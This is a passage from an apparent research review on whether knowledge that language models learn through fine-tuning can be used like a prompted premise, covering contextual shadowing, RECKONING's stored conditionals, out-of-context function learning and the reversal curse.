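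The researchers then had each model write questions about the news and answer them with the news in its prompt, and trained it on the questions and answers alone. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. Training a 14-billion-weight model on paraphrases did little, so it needed examples that used the definition rather than restated it.

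The gain disappeared almost entirely when the news came before each question in the training data. Park and colleagues call this "contextual shadowing". A gradient step depends on the error, and a model that has just read the news already predicts the answer, so there is little error left to learn from. Here, reading the news in context reduces how much of it training stores in the weights, rather than acting as a first step towards storing it.

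### Conditionals written into the weights

These methods write out consequences in advance, but a model can also learn to store statements so that it can reason from them later. In Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *RECKONING*, a small GPT-2 model receives facts and rules such as "If something is big then it chases the dog". It proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a set of specially trained weights.
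2. Take a few gradient steps on the facts and rules, as in ordinary language-model training.
3. Remove the text and answer the question with the updated weights.

The special training repeats this on many problems and adjusts the starting weights until the answers in step 3 are correct. It also requires the model to recite the facts it needs. The comparison model had the same training objectives, but its prompt contained the facts and rules.

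| Test | In the prompt | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems, five steps | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Family relations, six steps | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| Logic problems with irrelevant facts added, average | 70.9% | 82.5% |
| The same with five steps, larger GPT-2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |

The baseline for the two rows with irrelevant facts is a small GPT-2 that saw no facts, which still got about 64% of the logic problems right. The prompted models therefore gained little from their prompts, and the larger model with updated weights didn't gain much more. The small model's advantage of 11.6 points depended on training it to recite relevant facts. Without that requirement, the updated model did no better than one given unrelated facts. The prompted models were small, so these results don't show that current language models are as easily distracted.

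Even so, the experiment shows that the model can combine conditionals stored in its weights in chains of several steps. The weights are fixed before the model receives the question, so they pass the single-state test. They also pass part of the flexible-use test, since the model could recite the stored facts almost perfectly when there were no irrelevant ones.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a second case of flexible knowledge in weights, this time from ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, each under a meaningless name, from individual input-output pairs. It could then define many of them in Python, though no training example contained a definition. It could also find the input for a given output and, to a limited extent, combine functions. The fine-tuned model did better than GPT-3.5 with up to 200 examples in its prompt, but the researchers had chosen the tasks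 to show what fine-tuning can do and didn't let the prompted model reason step by step.

The reversal curse affects facts about celebrities but not functions. The researchers suggest this is because the model already knew how to invert simple functions. Training may have linked the new name to something like "add 14", which the model could then invert using its existing knowledge of addition. It had no such prior knowledge about Daphne Barrington. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that the ability to put a learned function into words changes from one pretraining checkpoint to another, even with the same kind of fine-tuning.

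### A premise or a list of its consequences

Capable models can therefore use a statement as a premise more readily when it is in the prompt than when they have learned it through ordinary fine-tuning. They can reverse the statement and combine it with others without training on it. The text remained in the prompt in these tests, so the results show what attention can do with stored keys and values. They don't show that a task vector or an instruction vector would support the same inferences.

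The tests show that a token patch can't in general be the change that training on the same sentence would produce. A single thought patch would also have to cover the reversed questions. Training on the sentence and its consequences comes closer to the prompt's effect, so the choice of what to train on matters as much as the fact that the information is in the weights.

But models can give similar answers even when they store facts differently. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), ordinary training left Gemma 3 at close to 0% on reversals. Training it to fill in masked parts of each fact raised this to 45% for the celebrities, but only if the masked parts sometimes included the name it would later have to produce. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse were no closer together than unrelated facts, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish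 the step between them from a step to an unrelated fact. The model seems to have stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries, although these measurements could have missed a more complicated link between them.

Enriched data may work in the same way. When Chaudhry and colleagues enriched one body of invented knowledge, fine-tuning worked better on that body but not on a second one they had not enriched. The model had learned the added conclusions, not a general way of drawing conclusions from its training data. In Carroll's terms, training on enriched data teaches the model Z directly, so it no longer has to infer Z from A and B.

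Withdrawing the statement would separate the two cases more clearly. If a user follows "femp are more dangerous than glon" with "that was a mistake", a model that uses the sentence as a premise should drop both the sentence and its reversal. If training has stored the two separately, correcting one might leave the other in place. The experiments with Gemini, Gemma and Qwen tested what models infer from a statement, but not whether they still infer it after the statement is withdrawn.
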